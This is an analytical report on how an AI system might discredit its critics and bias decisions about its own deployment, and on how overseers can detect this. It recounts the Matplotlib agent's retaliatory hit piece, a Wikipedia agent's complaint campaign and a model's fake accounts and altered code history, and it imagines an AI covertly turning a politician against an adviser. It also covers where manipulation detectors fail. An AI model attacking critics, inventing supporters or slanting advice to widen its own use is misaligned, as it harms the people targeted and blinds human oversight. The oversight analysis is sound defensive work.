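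To decide fairly how much to discount a critic's warning, the committee needs the critic's whole record, including the systems the critic raised no alarm about. Those are easy to forget because they rarely make news. The committee should also check that this critic, and not another, made the failed warnings. A failed warning about a weaker system or a different danger is less relevant to the present one. And sometimes nothing went wrong because somebody heeded the warning and fixed the fault.

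Warnings about probabilities are particularly easy to misjudge. Suppose a critic gives each of five releases a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and none of them does. If every estimate was correct and the releases were independent, there was a 59% chance that all five would pass without serious harm, yet the critic may seem to have been wrong five times. The record gives almost no reason to distrust a sixth warning, unless the critic had said that disaster was certain.

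No experiment described here tested how people treat honest warnings that turn out to be wrong. Barnes and colleagues found that made-up data in a scientist's earlier study damaged a new claim at least as much as made-up data in the study supporting that claim. A reputation for sloppy work did almost no damage. This suggests that past mistakes would hurt a critic most if someone presented them as dishonest, for example by saying that the critic exaggerates to raise money.

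Some attacks on critics are legitimate. In *Public backlash against science communicators*, Mede and Volk (2026) distinguish harassment from legitimate criticism of errors, misconduct or vested interests, and warn against treating valuable criticism as a disorder. Critics of a deployment may work for a competitor or want the budget for something else. If an organisation protected them from questions about their interests, rivals could easily exploit it. It can also ask the system's supporters about their interests and how many of their past promises came true. *Establishing a taxonomy of potential hazards associated with communicating medical science* notes that people who attack a scientist's qualifications typically don't apply the same scepticism to their own side.

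### The tobacco industry's campaign

Cigarette companies combined several of these methods over decades, and their internal documents record much of it. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) recounts that someone leaked a few thousand of these documents in 1994, and that a settlement with 46 American states released millions more starting in 1998.

By 1950, researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1954, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them to fund science rather than shun it, and to amplify researchers who doubted the link with disease. A few visible sceptics could help the industry by making scientists look divided and by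 showing smokers and officials who preferred not to believe the evidence that others doubted it too.

The industry later used similar methods to defend itself over secondhand smoke. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes Philip Morris's plan for regional teams of "independent" experts, overseen by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. Someone who heard from three of these experts might have thought they had reached the same view independently, when Philip Morris had recruited them all.

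The industry also tried to change what counted as evidence. Secondhand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by a factor of about 1.2 and of heart disease by about 1.3. *The Science for Profit Model* explains that the industry campaigned, in the name of "sound science", for officials to reject any study that did not find at least a doubling of risk. No study that measured these risks accurately could have met that standard. A committee considering an AI system could accidentally set a similarly impossible standard if it demanded proof of misalignment that no available test can provide.

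The industry attacked people and their work as well as the evidence. In the 1990s it began calling research it disliked "junk science". *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* found that an organisation with a grant from that foundation had recently dismissed concerns about e-cigarettes as "lies and junk science". *Social Studies of Science and denialism* quotes Wendell Potter, a former health insurance executive, who included efforts to "neutralize and harass opponents" among the industry's methods.

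The 1998 settlement dissolved three of the tobacco industry's research bodies, including the successor to the 1954 committee. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* concludes that the disinformation significantly delayed action on tobacco's harms. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from discrediting scientists, because tobacco is addictive and the industry also used other tactics. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) lists seven tactics, including advertising, front groups and political lobbying. The critics won the scientific argument, but people kept smoking in the meantime. For an AI system seeking wider use, a delay of a few months might be enough.

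### What a superhuman system could add

The tobacco companies did all this with human employees, so a campaign against critics doesn't need superhuman skill. But an AI system might do it faster, find more personal details about critics, and make its attacks appear to come from many separate sources.

Some evidence suggests that an AI could attack critics quickly. An AI agent has already published a personal attack on a volunteer who rejected its code for the software library Matplotlib, so it is possible to write and post one without a human campaign team. The effects of a persuasive conversation fade over weeks, so an attack that reaches committee members the day before a vote should do more damage than one that takes a month to prepare, though nobody has shown that the effects of attacks on critics fade at the same rate.

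Tailoring arguments to the listener's personal details added less than half a point on average in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Details about the critic look more useful, since a single financial interest was enough to lower people's ratings. An AI system could search 30 years of a critic's articles, talks and funders in minutes and find something that looks bad in almost anyone's career. But no one has shown that an AI would choose more damaging details than a competent human researcher.

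In Asch's experiments, three opponents had as much effect as fifteen, which suggests that apparent sources beyond the first few would add little. Those opponents were people in the same room, and anonymous accounts may carry less weight. Many accounts could still reach more listeners, but with any one committee, a system would probably gain more by silencing the last critic than by adding a hundredth supporter.

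The system's position as a trusted adviser could matter more than any of these. In Egelhofer's experiment, people punished an attacker they could see, but an official who asks an assistant whether a critic is reliable may not see the answer as an attack. The assistant could mention the critic's consulting contract and leave out the critic's correct predictions without making a false statement. The critic would have no chance to reply, because only the official would read the answer.

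Researchers could test this by adapting Barnes and colleagues' method. They would give officials a critic's warning about a proposal and one true sentence about the critic's financial interests. Half the officials would read the sentence in a briefing from an assistant they had used for months, and half in a message from a named supporter of the proposal. If ratings varied as much as in the original experiments, the researchers would need about 340 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. That is about half the effect that a financial interest had on the students' ratings.

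## Investigating an attack on a critic

When an organisation hears accusations against a critic, someone has to find out who made them, whether they are true, and whether the critic's warning is still valid. A February 2026 dispute over a few lines of code is a useful first case because both sides left a detailed record.

### The Matplotlib incident

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept into the code. The volunteers were struggling to review AI-written submissions, so the project required that any new code have a human contributor who could show they understood it. On 10 February, an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed it, noting that the task was for human contributors.

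*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, describes what happened next. The agent went through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him and published an essay of about 1,100 words on its website. It wrote that he felt threatened by AI, was protecting his "little fiefdom" and had acted out of prejudice. It then linked to the essay under the closed request and told him to "judge the code, not the coder", according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026).

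The agent also published a log of its work, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). By that account, it attacked Shambaugh only two hours after submitting the code. The agent found that the project had accepted at least seven of his speed improvements. It called him a hypocrite because one of them had made some code 25% faster, while its own rejected change gained 36%. This comparison doesn't account for why he refused. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and set it aside as a first task for newcomers, and describing it took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

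Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its essay rather than to his reply or the full discussion. This is one person's impression, and the people who followed each link may have differed to begin with. The news site Ars Technica then published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them and retracted the article.

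The attack didn't get the code accepted, and the agent apologised within about a day. Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual, but he was unusually well prepared for it. He already knew the author was an AI agent, had removed his personal details from data brokers' files, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. He believes a similar attack would work today against the right person.

### How far the agent acted on its own

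The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it running on their own computer with little supervision. The Shamblog charted the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the essay eight hours in. Hardly anyone could keep that up, so the chart is good evidence that software did the work. But the chart can't show whether someone had told the software to retaliate.

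Six days after the essay appeared, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In messages that The Shamblog quotes, the operator called the agent a kind of social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading the essay before it went online. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. After the essay drew criticism, the operator told it only to "act more professional". The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for those six days.

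The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent was invited to edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them.

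Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. The evidence separating the first two possibilities is weak, because much of it comes from the anonymous operator, who had a reason to play down their part. Shambaugh also took the fact that the essay stayed online after the apology as a sign that no operator was present, but The Register reported at the time that someone or something had removed it. One reader of his blog thought the essay was too unlike the agent's other writing and suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent. The agent probably acted without a specific order, but its operator had told it to blog often and handle disputes on its own.

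Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little, since an agent that attacks on command is dangerous too. That is right about the harm to targets, because either way an ordinary agent researched a named person and published an attack within hours of a refusal, at little cost and with no special skill. But an overseer who wants to know what a system is pursuing still has to find out whether an operator ordered the attack, because an ordered attack mainly reveals the operator's aims.

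The incident provides little evidence of long-term strategy. The agent attacked under its own name, published its methods and started a public fight over a minor improvement. Its log ended with four next steps, including a plan to document future incidents and "build a case for AI contributor rights". That is a longer-term aim, but Shambaugh found no further attacks. A patient system trying to get its code into widely used software would have done better to accept the refusal politely and look for a project with looser rules.

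### Later incidents

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an agent that had been editing and creating articles on subjects such as AI safety. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent then wrote a conduct complaint accusing an editor of harassment and asked others to file it on its behalf. The editor had tried to halt the agent with a string of characters designed to stop Claude models. On its blog, the agent called the block fair but portrayed the editors as hostile, and left out the complaint. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it objected to being interrogated about whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own subjects.

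The agent's operator told a reporter that he "might have suggested" it write about the experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). An investigator who had read only the blog could not have known this. The admission is also a reason to be cautious about the Matplotlib operator's denial.

The AISI tests in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people produced a more deceptive case. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the model spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into the software. When someone challenged it, the model used a fake account to vouch for itself and rewrote the record of its code changes. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also told a maintainer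 his warning was unfair. Although the model was trying to get malicious code accepted, not to widen its own use, an investigator should expect a system attacking a critic to use the same two methods, inventing supporters and altering the evidence.

Nobody seems to know how common these attacks are. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* documents the Matplotlib case, but a list of reported incidents can't show how many went unreported. In November, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents.

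### The accused adviser

A more capable system could turn people against a critic without the critic finding out. In the imagined story of a politician who dismisses an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill and comes to regret it, the AI also wants the politician to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. It says so in its usual helpful tone. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work this week. A think tank report has graphs showing that his foreign policy advice has been consistently misguided. Constituents' emails demand action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it has.

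Six sources seem to confirm the accusation, and all of them lead back to the AI in some way. Over the month in which this happens, the AI also makes many other surprising claims that turn out to be true, so the politician has no particular reason to doubt this one more than the others.

The story doesn't explain why the AI wants to get rid of the adviser. Suppose the adviser has warned of errors in the AI's budget reports, and the office will soon decide whether to let the AI approve spending.

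### Separating the warning from the person

An investigator can begin by writing down the critic's claim in one sentence, without the critic's name. Here it would be "The AI's budget reports contain errors that nobody is catching." That sentence could be true even if the adviser were lazy, unpopular with voters and wrong about foreign policy. But an accusation that he had invented his examples would bear directly on the claim, so the investigator should check it along with the reports.

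In the Matplotlib case, the sentence would be "This task is for human contributors." The agent did raise a relevant objection, that a project should judge code by its quality. The maintainers could consider that objection without discussing whether Shambaugh felt insecure.

### Counting independent sources

The investigator then has to find out where each accusation came from and which AI systems helped to make it. This includes asking who first made the accusation, when, and how they knew. The trail should lead back to a document that existed before the dispute or to someone who saw the events. Two sources are independent only if neither relied on the other and they didn't share a source.

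| What the politician hears | What the investigator checks | How it might lead back to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser has hardly been at work | Whether the chief of staff noticed this or read it somewhere | The AI wrote the attendance summary |
| A report finds his past advice misguided | The original data, the drafts and who commissioned the report | The AI fabricated the findings |
| Constituents want action on an issue he dismissed | A random sample of senders, by telephone | The AI wrote some emails and prompted real people to write others |
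| The case in his defence is weak | A case that a person prepares without the AI | The AI left out the best arguments |

Some arithmetic shows why the count matters. Suppose the politician starts with a 5% belief that the adviser is disloyal, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each independent source is three times as likely to accuse a disloyal adviser as a loyal one. With $k$ independent sources, the odds become:

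$$\text{odds of disloyalty} = \frac{1}{19} \times 3^{k}$$

Six independent sources raise the chance of disloyalty to 97%. If all six repeat one source, the chance is only 14%. If the chief of staff noticed the absence without help from the AI, there are two sources and the chance is 32%, although an absence may be weak evidence of disloyalty. And if the AI would have accused the adviser whether or not he was loyal, its accusation shouldn't change the politician's estimate.

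The same method can sort the agent's accusations against Shambaugh by the evidence for them. His own comment confirms that he refused the code because an AI had submitted it. Investigators can check the public record of his contributions, most of it older than the dispute, to see whether the project had accepted similar changes from him. The only source for the accusation that he acted out of fear is the agent's speculation. Hundreds of commenters might repeat it without adding an independent source.

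Tracing can show how many independent sources an accusation has, but not whether it is true. If an AI system reports that an adviser took bribes, bank records could prove it even if every newspaper learned of it from the AI. The records used for tracing can be incomplete or altered, so an organisation should keep its logs where the system can't change them. Public records can also help. In the Wikipedia case, an editor found evidence in the history of the agent's code that its operator had changed the code between the first attempt to halt the agent, which worked, and the second, which didn't. An organisation shouldn't use tracing to identify employees who raised a concern in confidence, and the law may protect them.

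### Timing and equal scrutiny

An investigator can learn more from the date of an accusation by comparing it with the dates of decisions about the system. If an office makes one such decision every 13 weeks, an accusation that arrived at a random time would have a 15% chance of falling in the two weeks before a decision. One accusation in that period is therefore weak evidence of a campaign. Accusations against three critics, each arriving independently at random, would have about a 0.4% chance of all falling in such periods.

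But accusations can also cluster before decisions for an innocent reason, because critics speak up then and their opponents respond. The investigator should therefore check whether questions about the system's supporters increased too. The investigator should also find out when someone began looking into the critic. The agent's log lists its research on Shambaugh after the closed request, under a heading about "gatekeeping", although most of the contributions it used against him were already public before the request was closed.

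Comparing the critic with supporters can reveal a double standard. In the adviser's case, the investigator could pick three officials who favour letting the AI approve spending and have people check their attendance and past advice in the same way. If their records are no better, the adviser's record is a poor reason to discount his warning. The agent's log contains no sign that it would have searched for evidence of hypocrisy in a maintainer who accepted its code.

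The investigator can also adapt the swap test to people by giving the assistant two files that differ only in whether the person described supports or opposes its wider use, then asking how far to trust each person. If the assistant judges the opponent more harshly, that would justify a closer look at everything it has written about critics.

### Answers from people who don't use the system

People who do not use the system should then examine the critic's claim. Two accountants could check a random sample of 50 budget reports against the original invoices, without seeing the AI's summary or knowing who raised the concern. If the AI makes an error in one report in 20, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one error, provided they recognise every error they see. Finding none would be good evidence against frequent errors, but they would probably miss a fault that appears in one report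 in 1,000.

Matplotlib's maintainers did something similar when they discussed the performance gain and decided it wasn't worth having. Their decision was less independent than the accountants' would be, because Shambaugh is on the same team. Someone outside the project could have repeated the speed test on several machines.

The critic should also see the accusations and be able to reply before anyone makes a decision. The reply should reach the same people as the accusations, in the critic's own words, not the system's summary. The invented quotations in Ars Technica show how an AI-assisted account can misrepresent a critic even without an apparent motive. The adviser might explain that he was away at a funeral, or show that the think tank had left out his successful forecasts. If he has no answer to the accusation that he invented his examples, the investigator should record that too.

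Shambaugh could reply because the attack on him was public. The adviser doesn't know he needs to, so the politician has to make a habit of telling people what an assistant has said against them. This is awkward, and it might warn someone who really is disloyal. If there is a serious risk that the accused person will destroy evidence, an investigator could secure the records first and ask for a reply a day or two later.

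### Protecting a wrong critic or dismissing a right one

An organisation that has seen unfair attacks on critics may start to protect a critic who is wrong. One sign is that the decision stays on hold after independent reviewers have tested the critic's claim and found nothing to support it. Other signs are that the critic replaces each failed claim with a new one, or that colleagues treat any question about the critic's evidence as an attack.

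Sympathy for Shambaugh could have led people to overlook a fair criticism of the project. One reader of his blog pointed out that a human newcomer's code would also have been rejected, and that the newcomer would have been annoyed at the wasted time. Another reader replied that a person would at least have learned something from the maintainers' feedback. The project could improve how it chooses tasks for beginners without accepting the agent's claims about Shambaugh's motives.

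The signs are different when the dismissed critic was right. The file contains pages about the critic's character, attendance and funding, but no answer to the critic's one-sentence claim. Everyone who judged the claim used the system to judge it. Colleagues who raised similar concerns stop mentioning them after the critic leaves, and the fault later appears in the logs or causes an accident.

People usually notice a needless delay, because those waiting for the system complain. They may never notice that they dismissed a correct warning. This is a reason to check even doubtful warnings when the check is cheap. If $p$ is the chance that the critic is right, $c$ the cost of a needless check and $h$ the harm from ignoring a correct warning, checking is worthwhile when:

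$$p > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

If ignoring a correct warning would do 20 times as much harm as a needless check, the threshold for checking is about a 5% chance of danger. For the committee that thought its critic an alarmist, the chance was still 14% after the warning, so it should have checked. The formula assumes that a check would find a real fault and that someone could fix it in time.

To find out how often it makes this error, an organisation can keep a list of the warnings it has rejected and have outsiders retest them after six months. If 3 out of 20 prove correct, it has been dismissing warnings with about a 15% chance of being right, three times the threshold in this example.

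## Detecting the system's influence on a deployment decision

Suppose a committee votes 7–3 to let an AI assistant send email without human review. Approval required six votes. Members had asked the assistant about the proposal, and it recommended approval. To judge whether the assistant influenced the decision, an overseer has to estimate how the committee would have voted without that advice, or with advice from someone who had nothing to gain.

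An assistant's recommendation to deploy it more widely is, on its own, weak evidence that it is pursuing its own wider use, because good advice and self-serving advice are often the same. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant has this aim. An assistant with this aim would recommend approving such proposals 95% of the time, while a well-behaved one would do so 70% of the time, because most of the proposals are sound. The recommendation then raises the overseer's estimate only from 10% to 13%.

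Members may also have wanted to approve the proposal before they asked anyone. Developers can have the same bias in their own decisions. The blogger Zvi argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that we should expect companies to rationalise changing their safety thresholds as they rush to release models. People with such motives would vote yes without an AI system's help. Anthropic still takes the possibility of AI influence seriously. According to Zvi, its August 2026 risk report lists "undermining decisions within major governments" among eight ways a misaligned model could cause catastrophic harm.

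Several kinds of record can improve the overseer's estimate, but the organisation has to start keeping most of them before the vote.

### Recording views before the advice

Officials' views, recorded before they see AI advice, help measure reliance and can also show who changed their mind before a vote. Each member should record their confidence and main reason, and someone outside the committee should keep the dated answers until after the vote. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this practice because it stops people from anchoring on the system's answer (giving too much weight to the first answer they see) and leaves a record that others can audit.

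In the example, the records might show that five members were in favour and five against before the advice, and that two then switched from no to yes. The overseer can ask those two what changed their minds and read the same material they did.

When the question has a numerical answer, researchers often calculate the weight that a person gives to advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

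If a member first wants to limit a pilot to 100 users, reads a recommendation of 500 and settles on 300, the weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this weight in pathology experts, who made one estimate alone and a second after seeing an AI system's estimate. The average weight was 0.51, and the experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether doing so made their own better or worse. A high weight therefore shows that the advice had an effect, but not that the advice was bad.

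People also change their minds just by looking at a question again. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants made a financial decision and rated their confidence, then saw either a recommendation or a message that no advice was available. They could then keep or change their choice. An organisation could withhold advice at random in the same way. Suppose that in 100 cases with advice, 20 people switch from no to yes and 8 switch from yes to no, a net gain of 12 points for yes. In 100 cases without advice, 7 switch to yes and 5 to no, a net gain of 2. The advice then accounts for about 10 points.

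Separating the assistant's influence from that of other advisers is harder. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) varied whether participants saw forecasts from an organisation's AI, a personal AI, a human expert or both AIs, and compared each participant's first and final forecasts. But real officials usually hear from the assistant, their colleagues and the vendor in the same week, so any of them could have caused a change of mind.

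Members' opinions of the advice are a poor substitute for these records. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 people decided how to divide a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. A member might likewise praise the assistant's help and vote as they would have without it.

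A first view isn't independent if the assistant has already shaped it. The five members who began in favour may have used the assistant every day for a year, or read a proposal it drafted. Recording views as soon as someone raises the idea, and again just before the vote, would capture more of this influence. But writing down a position may make people more inclined to defend it, so the assistant's effect could look smaller than it would have been if no views had been recorded.

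### Logging what an AI wrote, summarised or selected

A log can record which AI system worked on each document that reaches the committee, what the system did, what instructions it had and who gave them. The log should cover summaries as well as drafts. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) warns that a summary at the top of a page can act as an anchor for everything a person reads afterwards. A committee that starts with a one-page AI summary of a 200-page file is in a similar position.

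The assistant's choice of which documents to show the committee is easy to overlook as an influence, because people may have written every document in the file. Suppose the assistant searches 60 documents about the pilot, 20 of which raise objections, and picks 8 for the committee. A random choice would include two or three critical documents on average, and none only about 3% of the time. If none of the 8 is critical, someone should read the 20 that the assistant left out. They may be duplicates or complaints about faults that engineers have since fixed. The overseer can check them only if the log lists the documents the assistant rejected.

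The log should also cover the tests behind the documents. If it listed only who wrote each report, it would miss a model that had worked on the software behind the results. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* discusses a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had done such work.

In Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, readers can see an AI system's contribution and judge it separately. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. In its 24-minute review, the model first noted that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected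 that Anthropic had removed all details of an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

Readers can discount that review or check its points against other evidence, which they couldn't have done if staff had worked the same points into the report without mentioning the model. But the review's candour is weak evidence about the model's aims, since a misaligned system could also make a few reasonable criticisms to earn trust.

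Even a careful log will leave out a conversation on an official's own phone, or an argument that one member got from the assistant and repeated to another. Its entries may also be wrong if the system describes its own work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an AI agent's summaries of what it did against the raw record of its actions, which an overseer could do for a random sample. A log can show where the assistant had an opportunity to affect the decision, but to learn whether it did, the overseer has to compare people who had its help with people who didn't.

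### Giving some reviewers the file without AI help

An organisation can send each proposal to two reviewers and randomly choose which of them may use the assistant. The other works from the original documents, without AI summaries, and can ask human staff questions. If reviewers chose for themselves, the sceptics would probably choose to work without the assistant, and any difference in their verdicts might reflect their scepticism rather than the assistant's influence.

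The faults the two reviewers list can be as useful as their verdicts. If the unaided reviewers keep finding gaps in security testing that the aided ones miss, the assistant may be steering people away from that subject. Including some proposals with a known serious flaw, as in the proposed persuasion test, would help distinguish slanted advice from good explanations of sound proposals.

This comparison misses any bias introduced into the file before the reviewers receive it. If the assistant wrote the only report on its own pilot, both reviewers will rely on it, so the unaided reviewer needs access to the raw results and the authority to request new tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer should not benefit when the AI's work is approved. A manager whose bonus depends on the rollout would be a bad choice because they would have a reason to approve it even if the assistant did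 nothing to persuade them.

Outside reviewers can reject an argument that its writers found convincing. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to review the part of its February risk report that put the catastrophic risk from automated research and development at very low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this estimate. A committee that had read only the original report would have missed the problem, though the finding doesn't mean that the risk was high or that an AI system had shaped the argument.

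### Comparing answers to different officials

An assistant might tell a finance director mostly about costs and a security officer mostly about risks because they asked about different things. The overseer should therefore look for cases where two officials asked the same question, and compare the facts it gave them. If the assistant told one official that the pilot had sent 2 emails in 1,000 to the wrong person and told another that it had sent 6, at least one answer was wrong.

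Language models also vary their answers by chance. To allow for this, the overseer can replay the question many times with each official's earlier messages. Suppose the assistant is asked to list the pilot's main problems and mentions the misdirected emails in 45 of 50 replays with a sceptical member's messages, but in only 30 of 50 with an enthusiastic member's. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tests. The assistant is telling the enthusiastic member less about the problem, although it may only be trying to please them.

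The answers given to officials who are undecided, or who rely most on the assistant, should be compared separately. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, point out that covert influence may appear only with certain wordings or kinds of user. Averaging the answers to all ten members could hide a slant aimed at the two whose votes are in doubt.

Comparing conversations won't reveal a slant that the assistant applies equally to everyone, because its answers will match. The swap test, which changes only the name of the system in a proposal, suits that case better. Comparing conversations also intrudes on officials' privacy, and officials who expect someone to read everything may move their conversations somewhere that nobody logs. To reduce that risk, an independent reviewer could extract only the passages about the proposal.

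### Checking the system's forecasts

Proposals for wider use usually contain forecasts, such as how much money the assistant will save or how many errors it will make. An organisation can record each forecast before the vote and compare it with the result a year later. People with no stake in the assistant should measure the result.

Suppose 15 of the assistant's 20 forecasts about its own deployment were too favourable and 5 were too pessimistic. If errors in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. But forecasts for new projects are often optimistic whoever makes them, so the overseer also needs to compare these with the assistant's forecasts for other suppliers' products. If 14 of 20 of those were also too favourable, the assistant is probably optimistic in general, not only about its own deployment.

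The approval process can make even an unbiased forecaster look biased. Suppose ten proposals would each save £100,000. The assistant forecasts £120,000 for five of them and £80,000 for the other five, so its errors cancel out. If the committee approves only those with forecasts above £100,000, it will see five projects that each save £20,000 less than forecast, and it will never learn the results of the other five. The fairest comparison is with people's forecasts for the same approved projects, although forecasts by people who helped choose those projects will look biased for a similar reason.

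A developer can also underestimate the risk from its own models. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, according to The Next Web. The February report had left out the platforms on which contractors rate the models' answers, where filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months. This is a single error, and nothing suggests that a model caused it. If a company published a list of such corrections, outsiders could check whether its errors mostly understated the risk.

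Checking forecasts takes too long to protect the vote that relied on them, and some forecasts can't be checked at all. If an assistant puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and none happens, the true chance could still have been 0.1% or 10%.

### Why one vote is too few for a statistical test

An overseer might try to measure influence by comparing the votes of members who consulted the assistant with the votes of those who didn't. Suppose its advice raises a person's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60%. The number of people needed in each group is:

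$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.5, $p_2$ is 0.6 and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.55. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The result is 388 people in each group, or 776 in total. Detecting even much larger effects would require more people than a committee has.

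| Chance of a yes vote without advice | Chance with advice | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 1,565 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 |
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
| 50% | 80% | 39 |

If the committee assigned five of its ten members to use the assistant and kept the other five from using it, the two groups would have to differ by at least four votes for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A real effect of 10 percentage points would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time. At one proposal a quarter, this committee would take more than 19 years to cast 776 votes, and the developer would have replaced the assistant many times by then.

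Comparing each member's first view with their vote doesn't solve the problem. In the example, two members switched, both from no to yes. If switches in either direction were equally likely, two switches would go the same way half the time. If all the switches went the same way, it would take at least six for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Even then, the result would show only that members had changed their views, which a persuasive human presentation could also have caused.

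Statistical tests therefore have to use many pieces of advice or many decisions. The assistant can answer the same question thousands of times, which no committee can do. A large department can also pool routine decisions. Suppose it sends each software request to two reviewers, only one of whom uses the assistant. If the two disagree on 30% of requests, the department needs about 234 requests to detect a 10-point difference in approval rates, which takes about 12 weeks at 20 requests a week. The result would measure the assistant's average effect on those reviewers, but its effect on one important vote could be larger or smaller.

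An overseer can still audit the vote itself. Suppose the two members who switched to yes both mention the same AI summary, from which the assistant had omitted a failed security test. Without their votes, the proposal would have had five supporters and failed. The overseer can give all ten members the full test results and ask them to vote again. If the two switch back to no, the omission probably decided the original vote. If they still vote yes, it probably didn't, although by then they may be reluctant to admit that the assistant misled them.

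### Automatic detectors and false alarms

Since nobody can read every conversation, an organisation might have a second AI system search the transcripts for manipulation. Srivastav and colleagues tested this approach by having two small language models answer 4,000 prompts, half of them with a hidden slant of one of ten kinds, such as invented consensus, false authority or the covert promotion of a product. Other models then judged whether each answer was manipulative. The judges made very different mistakes when they did not know which kind to look for. GPT-5.4, for example, wrongly flagged 10% of the clean answers and missed 27% of the manipulative ones.

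These error rates have much worse consequences when manipulation is rare. The share of a detector's flags that are correct is:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{d \times m}{d \times m + f \times (1-m)}$$

Here $m$ is the share of conversations that are manipulative, $d$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of clean conversations that it wrongly flags. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 conversations and 100 of them (1%) are manipulative. At the error rates that Srivastav and colleagues measured, four of their judges would produce these results:

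| Judge | Manipulative conversations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 990 | 7% |
| o3 | 48 | 297 | 14% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 60 | 396 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98 | 6,534 | 1.5% |

GPT-5.4 would flag 1,063 conversations for people to read and miss 27 manipulative ones. Reading the flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take one person more than four working weeks. If only one conversation in 1,000 were manipulative, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. If 1% were manipulative, GPT-5.4 would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.7% for half of its flags to be correct.

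Telling the judge what to look for helps it catch more manipulation but also causes more false alarms. With definitions of all ten kinds of manipulation, GPT-5.4 missed 18% of the manipulative answers instead of 27%, but its false alarm rate rose from 10% to 21%. The test was also easier than real use, because the manipulation was obvious and contained in a single answer. An assistant that left one important fact out of each of 20 conversations would be harder to catch.

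Detectors can do better on narrower tasks. The scam detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless conversations (2.7%) and missed only 2 of 128 scams. But if 1% of conversations were scams, only about 27% of its flags would be correct. The true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 1.0% to 6.7%, in which case between 50% and 13% of flags would be correct.

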